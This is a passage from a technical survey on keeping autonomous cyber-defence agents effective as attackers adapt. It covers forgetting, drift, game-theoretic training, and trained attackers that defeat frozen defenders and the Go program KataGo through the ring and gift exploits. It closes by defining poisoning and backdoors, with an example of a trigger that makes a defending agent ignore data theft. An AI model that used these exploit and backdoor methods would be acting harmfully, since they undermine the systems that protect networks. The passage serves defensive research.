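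These figures come from Hypercube, a dataset with nine harmless apps for every malicious one, all from the same app market. Herzog and colleagues also ran five of the methods on three older datasets, where the scores fell slightly, stayed level or rose. Hypercube is probably the more realistic test, but an operator cannot use a monthly rate of decay from one dataset to predict how long a detector will last elsewhere.

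There seems to be no comparable study of an agent that chooses responses. In the closest work, McFadden and colleagues changed the attacker in MiniCAGE after training. Defenders trained against the B-line attacker lost 19 points against it and 104 against the Meander attacker. Training against a mixture of both reduced the loss against Meander to 79 but raised the loss against B-line to 40. When the test also mixed the attackers, the two groups of defenders scored almost the same, so variety in training made performance more even without improving it overall. McFadden and colleagues also found that 23 of the 66 papers they reviewed did not deal effectively with changing conditions, most often because they assumed a fixed attacker.

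### Catastrophic forgetting

An agent can keep learning by training on new data, but this can erase skills it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a neural network uses the same weights for many purposes. Suppose that recognising an old attack requires a certain weight to be near 2, and a new attack is easiest to recognise with that weight at −1. If the new data contain no examples of the old attack, training can move the weight to −1 without any penalty for failing to recognise the old attack.

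Kamol and colleagues measured it by teaching a network to name malware families, or groups of closely related programs. The network first learned 50 families and then five more at a time, and after each step they tested it on every family it had learned so far. The table gives the network's macro F1, out of 100, when it used features that the researchers extracted from the apps without running them.

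| Families so far | Trained only on the new families | New families plus stored old examples | Retrained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| 55 | 31.3 | 59.3 | 68.7 |
| 60 | 9.0 | 53.6 | 66.4 |
| 75 | 0.0 | 41.6 | 62.5 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 31.2 | 59.3 |

Learning five new families halved the score, and three more steps brought it almost to zero. This is an extreme case because each step added new families to identify, and the training data included no examples of the old ones. In a second, easier test, the network always classified apps as malicious or not, and each step added a new year of apps. After the final year, the score was 31.8 with training only on the latest year, 74.6 with stored examples and 91.4 with full retraining. A defender that keeps choosing from the same list of actions is closer to this second test.

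### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new things. This differs from forgetting, since a network might retain everything it has learned and still learn worse than a new one.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). In one experiment, they gave a network a long series of small tasks, each requiring it to tell apart two kinds of object in ImageNet pictures. They never tested it on earlier tasks, so forgetting could not lower its score. In the preprint's figures, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network without hidden layers achieves.

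In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, with all the earlier pictures still available for training. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. The experienced network was more accurate at first, but fell behind after about 40 kinds and ended about five percentage points lower.

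A third experiment is closer to network defence because it used PPO, the method used to train most of the defenders in the CAGE challenges. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. Standard PPO performed adequately at first, then got steadily worse. Its performance also collapsed in long runs with constant friction, perhaps because an agent that learns by trial and error gets different data as its behaviour changes.

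One cause is "dead" units. Some units output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. If training pushes such a unit's weights so far that the sum is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the network's error, so training doesn't change them and the unit stays dead. Dohare and colleagues also found that weights grew and that the remaining units became less varied.

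Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful units during training. It estimates a unit's usefulness from its recent activity and the size of its outgoing weights. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights and with outgoing weights of zero, so that it does not disturb the network. The method then exempts the unit from replacement for a while so that it has time to become useful. With 1,000 eligible units and a replacement rate of one in 100,000 per step, it replaces one unit every 100 steps. Continual backpropagation kept the networks able to learn in all three settings, although in the robot experiment it worked best together with a penalty on large weights.

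Later work suggests that dead units are only part of the problem. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) identified several independent causes and found that correcting just one often fails. Keeping each layer's outputs on a steady scale while gradually shrinking the weights worked well in most of their tests. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025) found that replacing single weights was more effective than replacing whole units in small networks and in networks that already rescale their layers' outputs. Replacing single weights could suit a defender, whose network is usually small.

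It is hard to say how soon this would affect a defender. An agent that faced one new task a month would need more than 160 years to reach its 2,000th, while one that faced a new task every day would need five and a half. The tasks in the experiment were also unrelated, unlike most successive versions of an attack. Retraining an agent from scratch each time avoids the problem but takes much more computing.

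### Replay, protection and added capacity

Continual learning methods let a network learn from a changing stream of experience without retraining from scratch. Most of them replay old data, limit changes to important weights or add capacity.

Replay is the simplest way to keep an agent from forgetting old skills as it learns new ones. The agent stores a sample of past experience and mixes it into each new training batch, so damage to an old skill raises the training error. Haque and colleagues report that in earlier work on malware, methods based on replay resisted forgetting better than other methods. In tests by Kamol and colleagues, replay often helped a great deal but usually fell short of full retraining. Stored logs also take up space and may contain confidential information.

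Concept drift can also make stored examples wrong. In the example of the remote-control program, replaying last year's data would keep training the agent to isolate laptops on which technicians are working. The agent should therefore forget some of what it learned, and someone or something has to decide which experience is out of date. Instead of replaying stored data, developers of simulated defenders can run old attackers again, which gives the current policy the fresh experience that PPO requires.

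Elastic weight consolidation protects weights instead of storing data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. After the network has learned an old task, the method estimates how important each weight was for it, then adds a penalty for changing that weight while the network learns a new task:

penalty = (λ/2) · F · (θ − θ*)²

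Here θ* is the weight's value after the old task, θ is its current value and F is its importance. Developers choose the number λ, which sets how strongly the method protects old skills overall. F is the average squared effect that a small change in the weight has on the log-probability of the network's outputs, so a weight with little influence on the old answers gets a small F. With λ = 1, changing a weight by 1 adds 5 to the penalty if its importance is 10, but only 0.05 if its importance is 0.1.

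Training then minimizes the sum of the new task's error and the penalty. Suppose both weights start at 0 and the new task alone would move each of them to 1, with an error of ½(θ − 1)². The minimum is then at θ = 1/(1 + F), so the important weight moves only to 0.09, while the unimportant one moves to 0.91. The network learns the new task mostly by changing weights that mattered little for the old one.

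With this method, a single network learned ten Atari games in sequence, though not as well as ten separate networks. The method has two weaknesses that matter for defence. Like progressive networks, it needs a signal that the task has changed, in this case to record θ* and F. It also fails when the network must tell old and new categories apart without being shown them together. In *Three Scenarios for Continual Learning* (2019), van de Ven and Tolias taught networks to recognise handwritten digits two at a time and tested them on all ten. Elastic weight consolidation scored about 20%, no better than using no protection, while replaying artificially generated digits scored over 90%. As protected weights accumulate, the network also becomes less able to learn anything new.

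The remaining approach gives new skills their own weights. Progressive networks do this by adding whole layers. Another method adds fewer weights by keeping the existing ones fixed and training a small module, called an adapter, that adds a correction to a layer's output. For a layer with a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, a typical adapter has one table of 1,000 by 8 and another of 8 by 1,000, or 16,000 weights instead of a million. The agent keeps the old skill exactly because the weights for it don't change. But it must know which adapter to use, and choosing the wrong one can be as harmful as forgetting, as happened when Cardiff's rule picked the wrong specialist policy in CAGE 2.

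### DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines

In 2017 DARPA announced Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme to develop systems that would keep learning while in use, apply old skills to new situations and retain what they already knew. Some teams built complete systems, and others looked for mechanisms in biology that engineers could copy, such as the way sleep appears to strengthen memories.

To compare such different systems, the programme needed measures that did not depend on the task. Researchers commonly write a(i, j) for the score on task j after training on task i. If there are T tasks, backward transfer is the average change in the earlier ones:

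backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [a(T, j) − a(j, j)], for j from 1 to T − 1

Suppose a defender scores 90 against attacker A after training on A, and 80 against B after training on B. After it has also trained on C, it scores 60 against A and 84 against B. The changes are −30 and +4, so backward transfer, the average change, is −13. A single final average would not show that the defender got much worse against A and slightly better against B.

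Baker, New and colleagues (2023) describe the programme's own measures in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*. There are five:

- performance maintenance, which tracks whether the score on a learned task holds up later;
- forward transfer, the benefit that one task brings to another the system has not yet trained on;
- backward transfer, the effect of new learning on old tasks;
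- performance relative to a specialist trained on one task;
- sample efficiency, which measures how much experience the system needs compared with that specialist.

The case studies applied the measures to five systems, whose tasks included simulated driving, flying and a strategy game. Systems that retained old skills better tended to learn new ones less readily, and learning quickly from few examples could make a system less robust. The programme therefore produced useful measures and various partial solutions, but no general method ready to install in a defender. None of the case studies included an opponent who chooses the next task to exploit what the system has forgotten.

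### Learning on a network under attack

Most continual learning methods assume that each new example comes with the correct answer, but in security that answer often arrives late. Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts on a new app take about a year to settle, and an estimate that an average company can manually examine about 80 suspicious programs a day. They compared several ways to use that effort over two years. The table gives the average F1 of the two detectors when analysts label a share of each month's apps, starting with those the detector is least certain about.

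| Share of apps labelled | Number of apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

With 709 well-chosen labels, Drebin gained more than half of the improvement that labelling every app would bring. At 80 apps per day, those labels would take about nine days, while labelling every app would take 900, longer than the two-year test. Kamol and colleagues tested a more recent method over a longer period and found that additional labels eventually added little. The method's F1 on apps from 2018 to 2025 was 61.7 with 50 labels per month, 70.1 with 200 and 70.5 with 400.

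This approach relies on the detector's ability to identify its own likely mistakes, which is also subject to drift. Herzog and colleagues checked how many of a month's errors were among the 400 apps that each detector ranked as most doubtful. Choosing 400 apps at random would catch 11.7% of the errors, while the best detector's selection caught 30.6%. By the end of the test, one measure of doubt was slightly worse than chance at separating errors from correct answers. The detectors also received immediate, error-free labels, so real operators should expect worse results.

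An agent can look for drift without labels by comparing recent data with older data. Methods that monitor the error rate are more common, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that they need true labels immediately. Monitoring the data can reveal that laptops now send twice as many messages, but not whether the extra messages are harmless. It also misses changes in what the data means if the data still looks the same. A drift alarm from this kind of monitoring should therefore prompt an operator to investigate, and should not trigger retraining by itself.

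An agent that chooses responses lacks a reward to learn from once it is in use, because the reward depends on knowing which hosts an attacker controls. When it restores a machine, it also can't observe what would have happened otherwise. The battlefield agents described by Kott and Stump would have only a few examples to learn from, some of them planted by the enemy. Small changes to the weights would teach them little from each example, but larger changes would increase the risk of forgetting earlier learning.

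Agents that lose contact with each other learn from different events, so they have to combine what they learned when the link returns. Federated averaging, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, averages the agents' network weights, counting each agent in proportion to its number of training examples. If a given weight is 2 in an agent trained on 300 examples and 1 in an agent trained on 100, the merged weight is (300 × 2 + 100 × 1)/400 = 1.75.

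Averaging weights works best if the agents started from the same weights and have not drifted far apart. Suppose two agents started from different weights. In one, the first unit responds to failed logins and the second to network scans. In the other, the roles are reversed. Both agents work, but averaging their weights produces two identical units that respond equally to both signs, so the merged network can no longer tell them apart. Averaging also dilutes rare experience. If only one of 20 equally weighted agents has encountered a new attack, the merged network receives just 5% of the resulting change in that agent's weights.

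Agents can avoid averaging by exchanging stored examples or separate modules, an approach DARPA funded in a later effort, Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning. One of its projects, described in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2023), started all agents with the same frozen network. Each agent learned one of 102 image tasks and shared only a small task-specific module and the information needed to recognise when to use it. Every agent could then perform all the tasks without overwriting what it had already learned. The design is promising for agents with intermittent links, but it was tested on correctly labelled images and on tasks different enough for the agents to tell apart. Two versions of the same intrusion would be much harder to distinguish.

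### Learning in weights and in memory

Agents built on language models can adapt without changing any weights, because a language model computes its answer from its context, the text it is currently given. If an operator adds the sentence "Technicians now use this remote-control program on weekdays", the model can take this into account in its next decision. One such sentence may replace many training examples, but the model can also overlook or misapply it, and the sentence stops having an effect when it leaves the context.

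An agent can keep such lessons for longer by writing notes to a file or database and retrieving them later. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Qizheng Zhang and colleagues had an agent maintain a collection of strategies drawn from its successes and failures. Their method improved results on agent tasks by an average of 10.6 percentage points over strong alternatives, with the same language model and no change to its weights.

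They also found that an agent can lose its notes abruptly. In one experiment with an earlier method, a language model rewrote all its notes at every step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes at all. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding and editing separate entries instead of rewriting them all. An agent can therefore forget even when its weights don't change, although a lost note is much easier to find and restore than a lost skill.

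A language model can also write its own training data and use it to change its weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, which reads a passage, writes out facts that follow from it and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards it for writing facts that improve its later answers. Accuracy on questions about the passages, asked without showing the text again, rose from 32.7% to 47.0%. Training on the passages alone reached only 33.5%, so the self-written facts accounted for nearly all the gain. But when SEAL learned one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages got worse. Testing a single set of self-written data also took 30 to 45 seconds, longer than Nyberg and colleagues' cyber range allows between decisions.

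*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model using a second copy of it as the teacher. The teacher is given an example of the desired behaviour in its context. The other copy attempts the task without the example, and training moves its answers towards the teacher's. Because the model learns from its own attempts, its behaviour changes less than when it copies the examples directly. The model learned new tasks better and forgot less than with ordinary training on examples. The method still needs good examples, which a defender facing a new attack may not have.

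Kinds of learning also differ in how easily an operator can reverse them. Training spreads the effect of one example over many weights, and later training builds on that effect, so nobody can simply subtract it.

| Where the agent stores what it learns | What it can retain | How an operator can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Its main weights | Skills and patterns from many examples, until later training overwrites them | Restore an earlier copy, which also removes everything learned since |
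| An adapter on frozen weights | A separate skill, as long as the agent selects the right adapter | Remove the adapter |
| Its current context | Facts and instructions that fit, for one session | Delete the text or start a new session |
| Stored notes | Facts and strategies, as long as the agent finds and applies them | Delete the note and any later notes that rely on it |
| Weights trained on self-written data | Knowledge it can use without looking it up, including any mistakes in the data | Restore an earlier copy and retrain without the faulty data |

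An operator can use these options only if the agent keeps dated copies of its weights and records where each note came from. None of them reverses what the agent has already done, such as erasing a server because of a false note.

Memory is better suited to facts that change quickly, such as which programs technicians use this month, and weights to skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising an intrusion from a combination of weak signs. A disconnected agent could therefore keep its tested weights, record new experience as notes, and leave retraining until the link returns and its developers can test the result. This limits how much it can learn alone, and the notes may not be enough if the attacker uses a method that the frozen network cannot represent.

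## What happens when the opponent learns too

An attacker changes in response to what the defending agent does, while an office's software and habits change for other reasons. If the agent isolates every laptop that runs a remote-control program, an intruder will stop using such programs and try a method that the agent handles less well. Ordinary drift can help a defender by luck, but a competent opponent looks for changes that hurt it.

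Tests on past attacks therefore tend to overstate how well an agent will perform, because those attackers did not choose their methods to defeat it. How quickly real opponents adapt depends on what they have to change. Nadeem, Verwer and Yang (2023) write in *Learning About the Adversary* that malware authors often disguise a program by encoding or encrypting it. An attacker's tactics and working methods reflect training and are much harder to change. An attacking program that learns has fewer such habits, so it would probably change its tactics more readily than a human team.

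### Best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a strategy is a complete rule for playing, such as a trained policy. Let U(d, a) be the defender's average score when it uses strategy d against the attacker's strategy a. The defender's best response to a is the strategy d that gives the highest U(d, a). In a zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses, so the attacker's best response to d is the strategy a that gives the lowest U(d, a).

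Hammar, Li and colleagues (2024) study a game of this kind in *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*. In its simplest version, the defender has one server and uses alerts to estimate the probability that an attacker controls it. A best response for the defender is to restore the server once this probability reaches a threshold. The attacker, who knows the estimate, does best to break in only while it is low.

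An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Either strategy may be mixed, meaning that the player chooses at random among several policies with fixed probabilities. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees an average score of at least V, the value of the game, against any attacker. The exploitability of a strategy d is how far its worst case falls below that:

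exploitability(d) = V − min U(d, a), taken over all attacker strategies a

In rock, paper, scissors, for example, if a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the value of the game is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because the opponent can win every game with paper. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter.

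Two learners that each play the best response to the other's last strategy never reach this equilibrium. Suppose the attacker starts with rock. The defender switches to paper, the attacker to scissors, the defender to rock, the attacker to paper and the defender to scissors. The attacker then returns to rock, and the cycle repeats. Each learner wins after its own update, so a chart of its recent results would show repeated improvement, but neither becomes harder to beat.

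Hammar and colleagues observed the same pattern in their network game. When both sides repeatedly learned best responses, the defender's costs kept oscillating as the players cycled through strategies. A simple remedy is fictitious play, in which each player plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies instead of the latest one. In rock, paper, scissors, the overall share of each move in each player's choices then approaches one third.

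Real network defence is not exactly zero-sum. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) point out in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* that the two sides value the same outcome differently. An hour of lost work costs a company money but may bring a data thief nothing. An equilibrium of such a game does not guarantee the defender a minimum score, because an attacker might accept a worse result for itself to do more damage. A cautious defender can still plan as if the attacker gained everything the defender lost, which is how Hammar and colleagues set up their game.

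### A worked example from MiniCAGE

McFadden and colleagues measured how scores in MiniCAGE changed when they changed the attacker. Those scores can be read as a small zero-sum game in which the defender picks a row and the attacker picks a column. The last row is calculated from the other three.

| Defender | Against B-line | Against Meander | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −104.1 |
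| Trained on Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −79.0 |
| Trained on both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −79.2 |
| Random choice: 68% trained on Meander, 32% trained on both | −66.6 | −66.8 | −66.8 |

An operator who installs only one defender, and expects the attacker to find out which, should pick the one trained on Meander. Its worst case of −79.0 is slightly better than that of the defender trained on both. But a random choice between these two before each game does better. If x is the share of games with the Meander-trained defender, the average scores against the two attackers are equal when:

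−79.0x − 40.2(1 − x) = −61.0x − 79.2(1 − x)

The solution is x = 39/57, or about 68%. The defender's worst average score is then about −66.8, roughly 12 points better than the best single defender. The attacker can hold the defender to this score by playing B-line 32% of the time and Meander 68%. Against that mixture, the B-line specialist would score about −77, so adding it to the random choice would not help.

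The benefit holds only if the attacker does not know which defender is running in a given game, though the attacker may know the percentages. The calculation ignores the uncertainty in the scores. The 95% confidence interval for the Meander-trained defender against B-line runs from −97.2 to −60.9, which is three times as wide as the improvement. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, although the principle does not depend on them.

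More importantly, the guarantee covers only two attackers. Suppose that against a new attacker, the Meander-trained defender scores −150 and the defender trained on both scores −50. The random choice would average −118 against it. Changing the shares to 25% for the first defender and 75% for the second would bring the worst average back to about −75. But if every available defender scores −150 against the new attacker, changing the shares won't help, and the operator needs a new policy. An attacker who can train against the mixture will look for such a strategy.

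### Training against a population

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. The two sides in network defence have different actions, so developers instead train an attacker and a defender against each other, in turns or at the same time. Both can improve without human examples, but each mostly meets the other's current strategy. They may therefore cycle through the same strategies or never try a strategy that would expose a weakness.

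Population training keeps many opponents available to train against. The best-known early example is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. DeepMind kept a league of current agents and frozen earlier copies. It also trained some agents mainly to find weaknesses in others rather than to play well overall. An agent that forgot how to beat an old strategy would soon lose to a frozen copy that used it.

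Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017, combines a population with the calculation in the MiniCAGE example. Lanier and colleagues describe the loop as follows:

1. Start with a few attacker and defender policies.
2. Play every attacker against every defender in the simulator to estimate the average scores.
3. Calculate an equilibrium of the resulting table, which gives each side a mixture of its policies.
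4. Train a new defender as a best response to the attacker's mixture, and a new attacker as a best response to the defender's.
5. Add both to the table and repeat, until neither new policy improves on the existing mixture.

In MiniCAGE, the next round would train an attacker against the 68/32 mixture. If this attacker lowered the defender's average from −67 to −90, the next defender would have to handle it as well as the earlier attackers, which stay in the table.

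Filling in the table takes the most computation because each entry requires many simulated games. The table has 400 entries with 20 policies on each side, and 1,600 with 40. Lanier and colleagues show that far fewer entries have to be accurate. Checking whether the defender could do better requires only the results of every defender policy against the attacker policies in the equilibrium mixture, and the same applies with the sides reversed. If each mixture uses three of 20 policies, 20 × 3 + 20 × 3 − 3 × 3 = 111 entries are needed.

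Nobody knows the final mixtures in advance, so the method predicts most entries with small neural networks and simulates those that matter most to the estimated equilibrium and are most uncertain. It also simulates some entries at random, because the networks' uncertainty estimates miss some errors. On two cyber-defence simulators, this gave the least exploitable strategies at the smallest simulation budgets. The exploitability measure covers only policies already in the table, so it excludes any attack that no training run has found.

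*PoolFlip* (2025) applies PSRO to an extension of FlipIt, a game in which two players make hidden moves to take control of a resource. The defenders it trained coped with an extended set of evolving attackers. But FlipIt leaves out the hosts, processes and connections of a real network, so the result is better evidence for the training method than for any particular defender.

### Working out who the opponent is

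An equilibrium strategy protects against the worst-case attacker even if the actual one is careless, so an agent that can recognise its opponent may do better. Some defenders learn to recognise attackers implicitly. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* describes an agent whose mix of actions differed from one attacker to another, although training had only rewarded it for good results. Other systems build an explicit model of the attacker, usually from intrusion alerts.

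Nadeem and colleagues describe two such systems. One, ASSERT, groups alerts by their apparent purpose, the service under attack, the direction of movement, the speed and the source. It compares each new group with its existing models of attack behaviour and updates the closest model, or creates a new one if none is close enough. In a month at a working security centre, it reduced tens of millions of alerts to 20 to 25 models, which analysts could use to spot, for example, a persistent attack on a login service.

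SAGE groups alerts into episodes, such as a scan or data theft, and arranges the episodes in a sequence for each pair of attacker and victim. From these sequences, it learns which steps tend to lead to which outcomes, and it draws the paths attackers took to reach a goal. The model works backwards from the end of each sequence because the most serious alerts are rare and come last, and methods that rely on frequency would discard them as noise. Its data included about 330,000 alerts from six teams in a 2018 student competition.

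Both systems help analysts understand an attack but do not choose a response. Neither can model an attacker's action that raises no alert, a serious limitation that Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge, so the most skilful opponents are the hardest to model.

Hammar and colleagues connect a model of the opponent to the choice of action. Their defender keeps a list of hypotheses, called conjectures, about the attacker and the network, and gives each a probability. After every observation, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

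new P(h) = P(observation | h) · old P(h) / Σ P(observation | h′) · old P(h′)

Here h is one hypothesis, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose the defender considers a short-sighted and a far-sighted attacker equally likely, then sees a burst of alerts that has probability 0.3 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. The probability that the attacker is short-sighted rises to 0.75, and a second such burst would raise it to 0.9. The defender draws a hypothesis according to these probabilities, simulates a few steps ahead as if it were true, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. It does not have to retrain a neural network.

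The NotPetya malware spread worldwide in 2017. Researchers at first took it for a version of the Petya ransomware, and many organisations responded as they would to extortion. Its purpose was destruction, and the mistake delayed effective responses. A defender that keeps several hypotheses open can correct such a mistake sooner, provided that the right one, or one close to it, is among them.

In simulations with two hypotheses about how far ahead the attacker planned, the probabilities settled on the right one after five steps. The defender's costs were also much steadier than when both sides learned best responses. The method needed about 7 minutes of computing to converge with two hypotheses about the attacker and 137 minutes with eight.

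Hammar and colleagues prove that the probabilities concentrate over time on the hypotheses that best fit the observations. For hypotheses about the network, the proof applies only while the network stays the same. When the number of users changed at every step, the probabilities never settled. Even the best-fitting hypothesis may be wrong, because people write the list of hypotheses and may leave out the correct one.

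They also tested the method on a virtual copy of a network with 64 servers and compared it with Snort, a widely used program that detects and blocks intrusions using fixed rules. Halfway through, they changed the mix of alerts from users and the attacker, and the method adjusted. It was among the best at both blocking attacks and letting users through, while each of two Snort settings did well at only one. But the attacker attacked at every step and never reacted to the defence. The test is good evidence that the method adapts to drift, but the evidence about opponents who adapt still comes only from the simulations.

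### A trained attacker against frozen defenders

*Trident*, an August 2026 preprint by Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, describes an experiment in CAGE 4 in which attackers learned while the defenders were frozen. The researchers trained a separate attacker against each of four defenders and compared these attackers with the simulator's scripted attacker and with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives the defenders' average scores over 500-step games.

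| Defender | Scripted attacker | Ordinary learned attacker | *Trident*'s attacker | Worsening under *Trident*'s attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | −202 | −311 | −2,084 | 930% |
| Hierarchical, HMARL3 | −133 | −272 | −850 | 541% |
| Hierarchical, HMARL4 | −941 | −315 | −2,242 | 138% |
| MARL, a team without a hierarchy | −171 | −262 | −1,717 | 903% |

Each percentage is the additional loss divided by the loss against the scripted attacker. For HMARL3, the loss rose from 133 to 850 points, an increase of 541%. The four percentages average 628%, compared with an average of 36% for the ordinary learned attacker.

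This measure makes a defender that started with a small loss look especially fragile. HMARL3 has a much higher percentage than HMARL4, although it lost only 717 additional points and HMARL4 lost 1,301. Adding up the four defenders' losses gives a lower figure. The total rose by 376% under *Trident*'s attackers. It fell by 20% under the ordinary learned attackers, because they did much worse than the script against HMARL4.

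Training an attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker may exist. A tester who had used only the ordinary learned attacker would have concluded that HMARL4 was safer against an opponent that learns, when in fact the attacker's training had failed to find a good response. The ranking of the methods can also change. In CyberWheel, another simulator, the scripted attacker left the defender with 4,575 points, *Trident*'s attacker with 36 and the ordinary learned attacker with −66.

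Some of the damage in CAGE 4 may not have required an attacker that learns. The losses of KEEP and H-MARL Expert rose sixfold against Rice and colleagues' service-disrupting attacker, an increase of roughly 500% on *Trident*'s measure. So frozen defenders do badly against opponents unlike those they trained on, whether or not these opponents adapt. *Trident* adds that training can find such opponents automatically.

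These experiments all took place in simulation, where the attackers could play many games against defenders that never adapted. A real intruder seldom gets that many attempts, because failed ones may raise an alarm. But the weights of both reference defenders are public, and someone with a copy of a defender could practise against it in private. The experiments do not show how well a defender would do if its developers retrained it between attacks.

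### The experience with Go programs

The longest series of attacks and repairs concerns the board game Go, in which players place stones to surround territory and capture groups by enclosing them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, although amateurs could beat it. It induced KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo did not recognise the danger. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help.

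KataGo's developers responded from December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from such positions. The program then defended well against the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether it could also resist attackers trained against the improved version. They tried two further defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network.

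The table shows how often new attackers won. Search is the number of steps the defending program spends looking ahead before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman with about 64 steps.

| Defending program | Attack | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
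| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new gift attack, KataGo gave away two stones as if it could capture one back, although the rule against repeating a position forbade the recapture. The developers added examples of this attack and of a new ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, but Tseng and colleagues still found a ring attack that beat the network from May. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People can see that the variations are nearly the same and can easily defend against all of them. KataGo's learned representation evidently does not capture what the variations have in common.

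Both sides made lasting progress over the nine rounds, rather than going through a simple cycle as in rock, paper, scissors. With enough search, the improved versions of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, partly because their training data still included games from the earlier rounds. The attackers also beat earlier versions of KataGo. However, KataGo's progress did not protect it from the next attacker.

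The transformer's failure suggests that the convolutional architecture was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions may never expose a shared mistake. They suggest using PSRO instead, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, but they tested neither alternative.

### Closing gaps or moving them

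The Go results show that training against a known attack teaches an agent to resist that particular attack, and takes fairly little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. This favours a defender who has already seen the attack, but on a real network an attack usually has to hit someone before defenders see it.

The same results give little reason to hope that enough rounds will eventually close every gap. Training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the final version of KataGo. When KataGo searched only 256 steps ahead, training an attacker that won most games took less computing than it had against the original, undefended program. The same attacker hardly ever won when KataGo searched much more. Continued training increased the computing needed for an attack mainly when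 KataGo could also check its judgement by looking ahead. Most defenders in the CAGE challenges choose actions directly from their observations, without such a search, so they may gain less from continued training.

Network defence is also harder than Go because a Go program sees the whole board and plays by fixed rules. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) notes that a network defender has no single game to master, and that the game itself changes. An agent trained against a large population of attackers in last year's simulator may miss weaknesses introduced by this year's software.

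Defenders also have advantages that a Go player lacks. They can change the game by removing a vulnerable service or replacing stolen passwords, and some of these changes block many variations of an attack at once. They can hide which policy is running, limit how often an outsider can test it, and penalize the attacker for failed attempts. Continued training is therefore more useful for making attacks steadily harder than for producing a defender without weaknesses.

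Researchers could measure whether retraining closes gaps in the defenders faster than it opens new ones. They could retrain the four CAGE 4 defenders on *Trident*'s attacks, train new attackers against the results, and repeat this for several rounds. Retraining would be closing gaps faster if each new attacker needed more games to do the same damage and the defenders kept their scores against the old attackers. If new attackers needed no more training than earlier ones, as happened with KataGo when it used little search, operators would have to rely on retraining the defenders before the next attacker was ready.

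## How an opponent can corrupt what the agent learns or sees

The attackers that beat KataGo and the CAGE 4 defenders did not tamper with their opponents' training. An opponent can also interfere with the data that an agent learns from or acts on. Evasion means crafting an input so that a trained system misjudges it, while poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a certain trigger.

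Suppose an intruder wants to copy a company's files without setting off an alarm. In an evasion attack, the intruder would make the transfer look like a routine backup. In a poisoning attack, the intruder would first train the agent to treat large transfers as normal. With a backdoor, the agent would still stop other thieves but ignore any transfer that carried the trigger.

| Attack | When it acts | What the opponent must be able to influence |
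|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After training, on one input at a time | Its own files or traffic |
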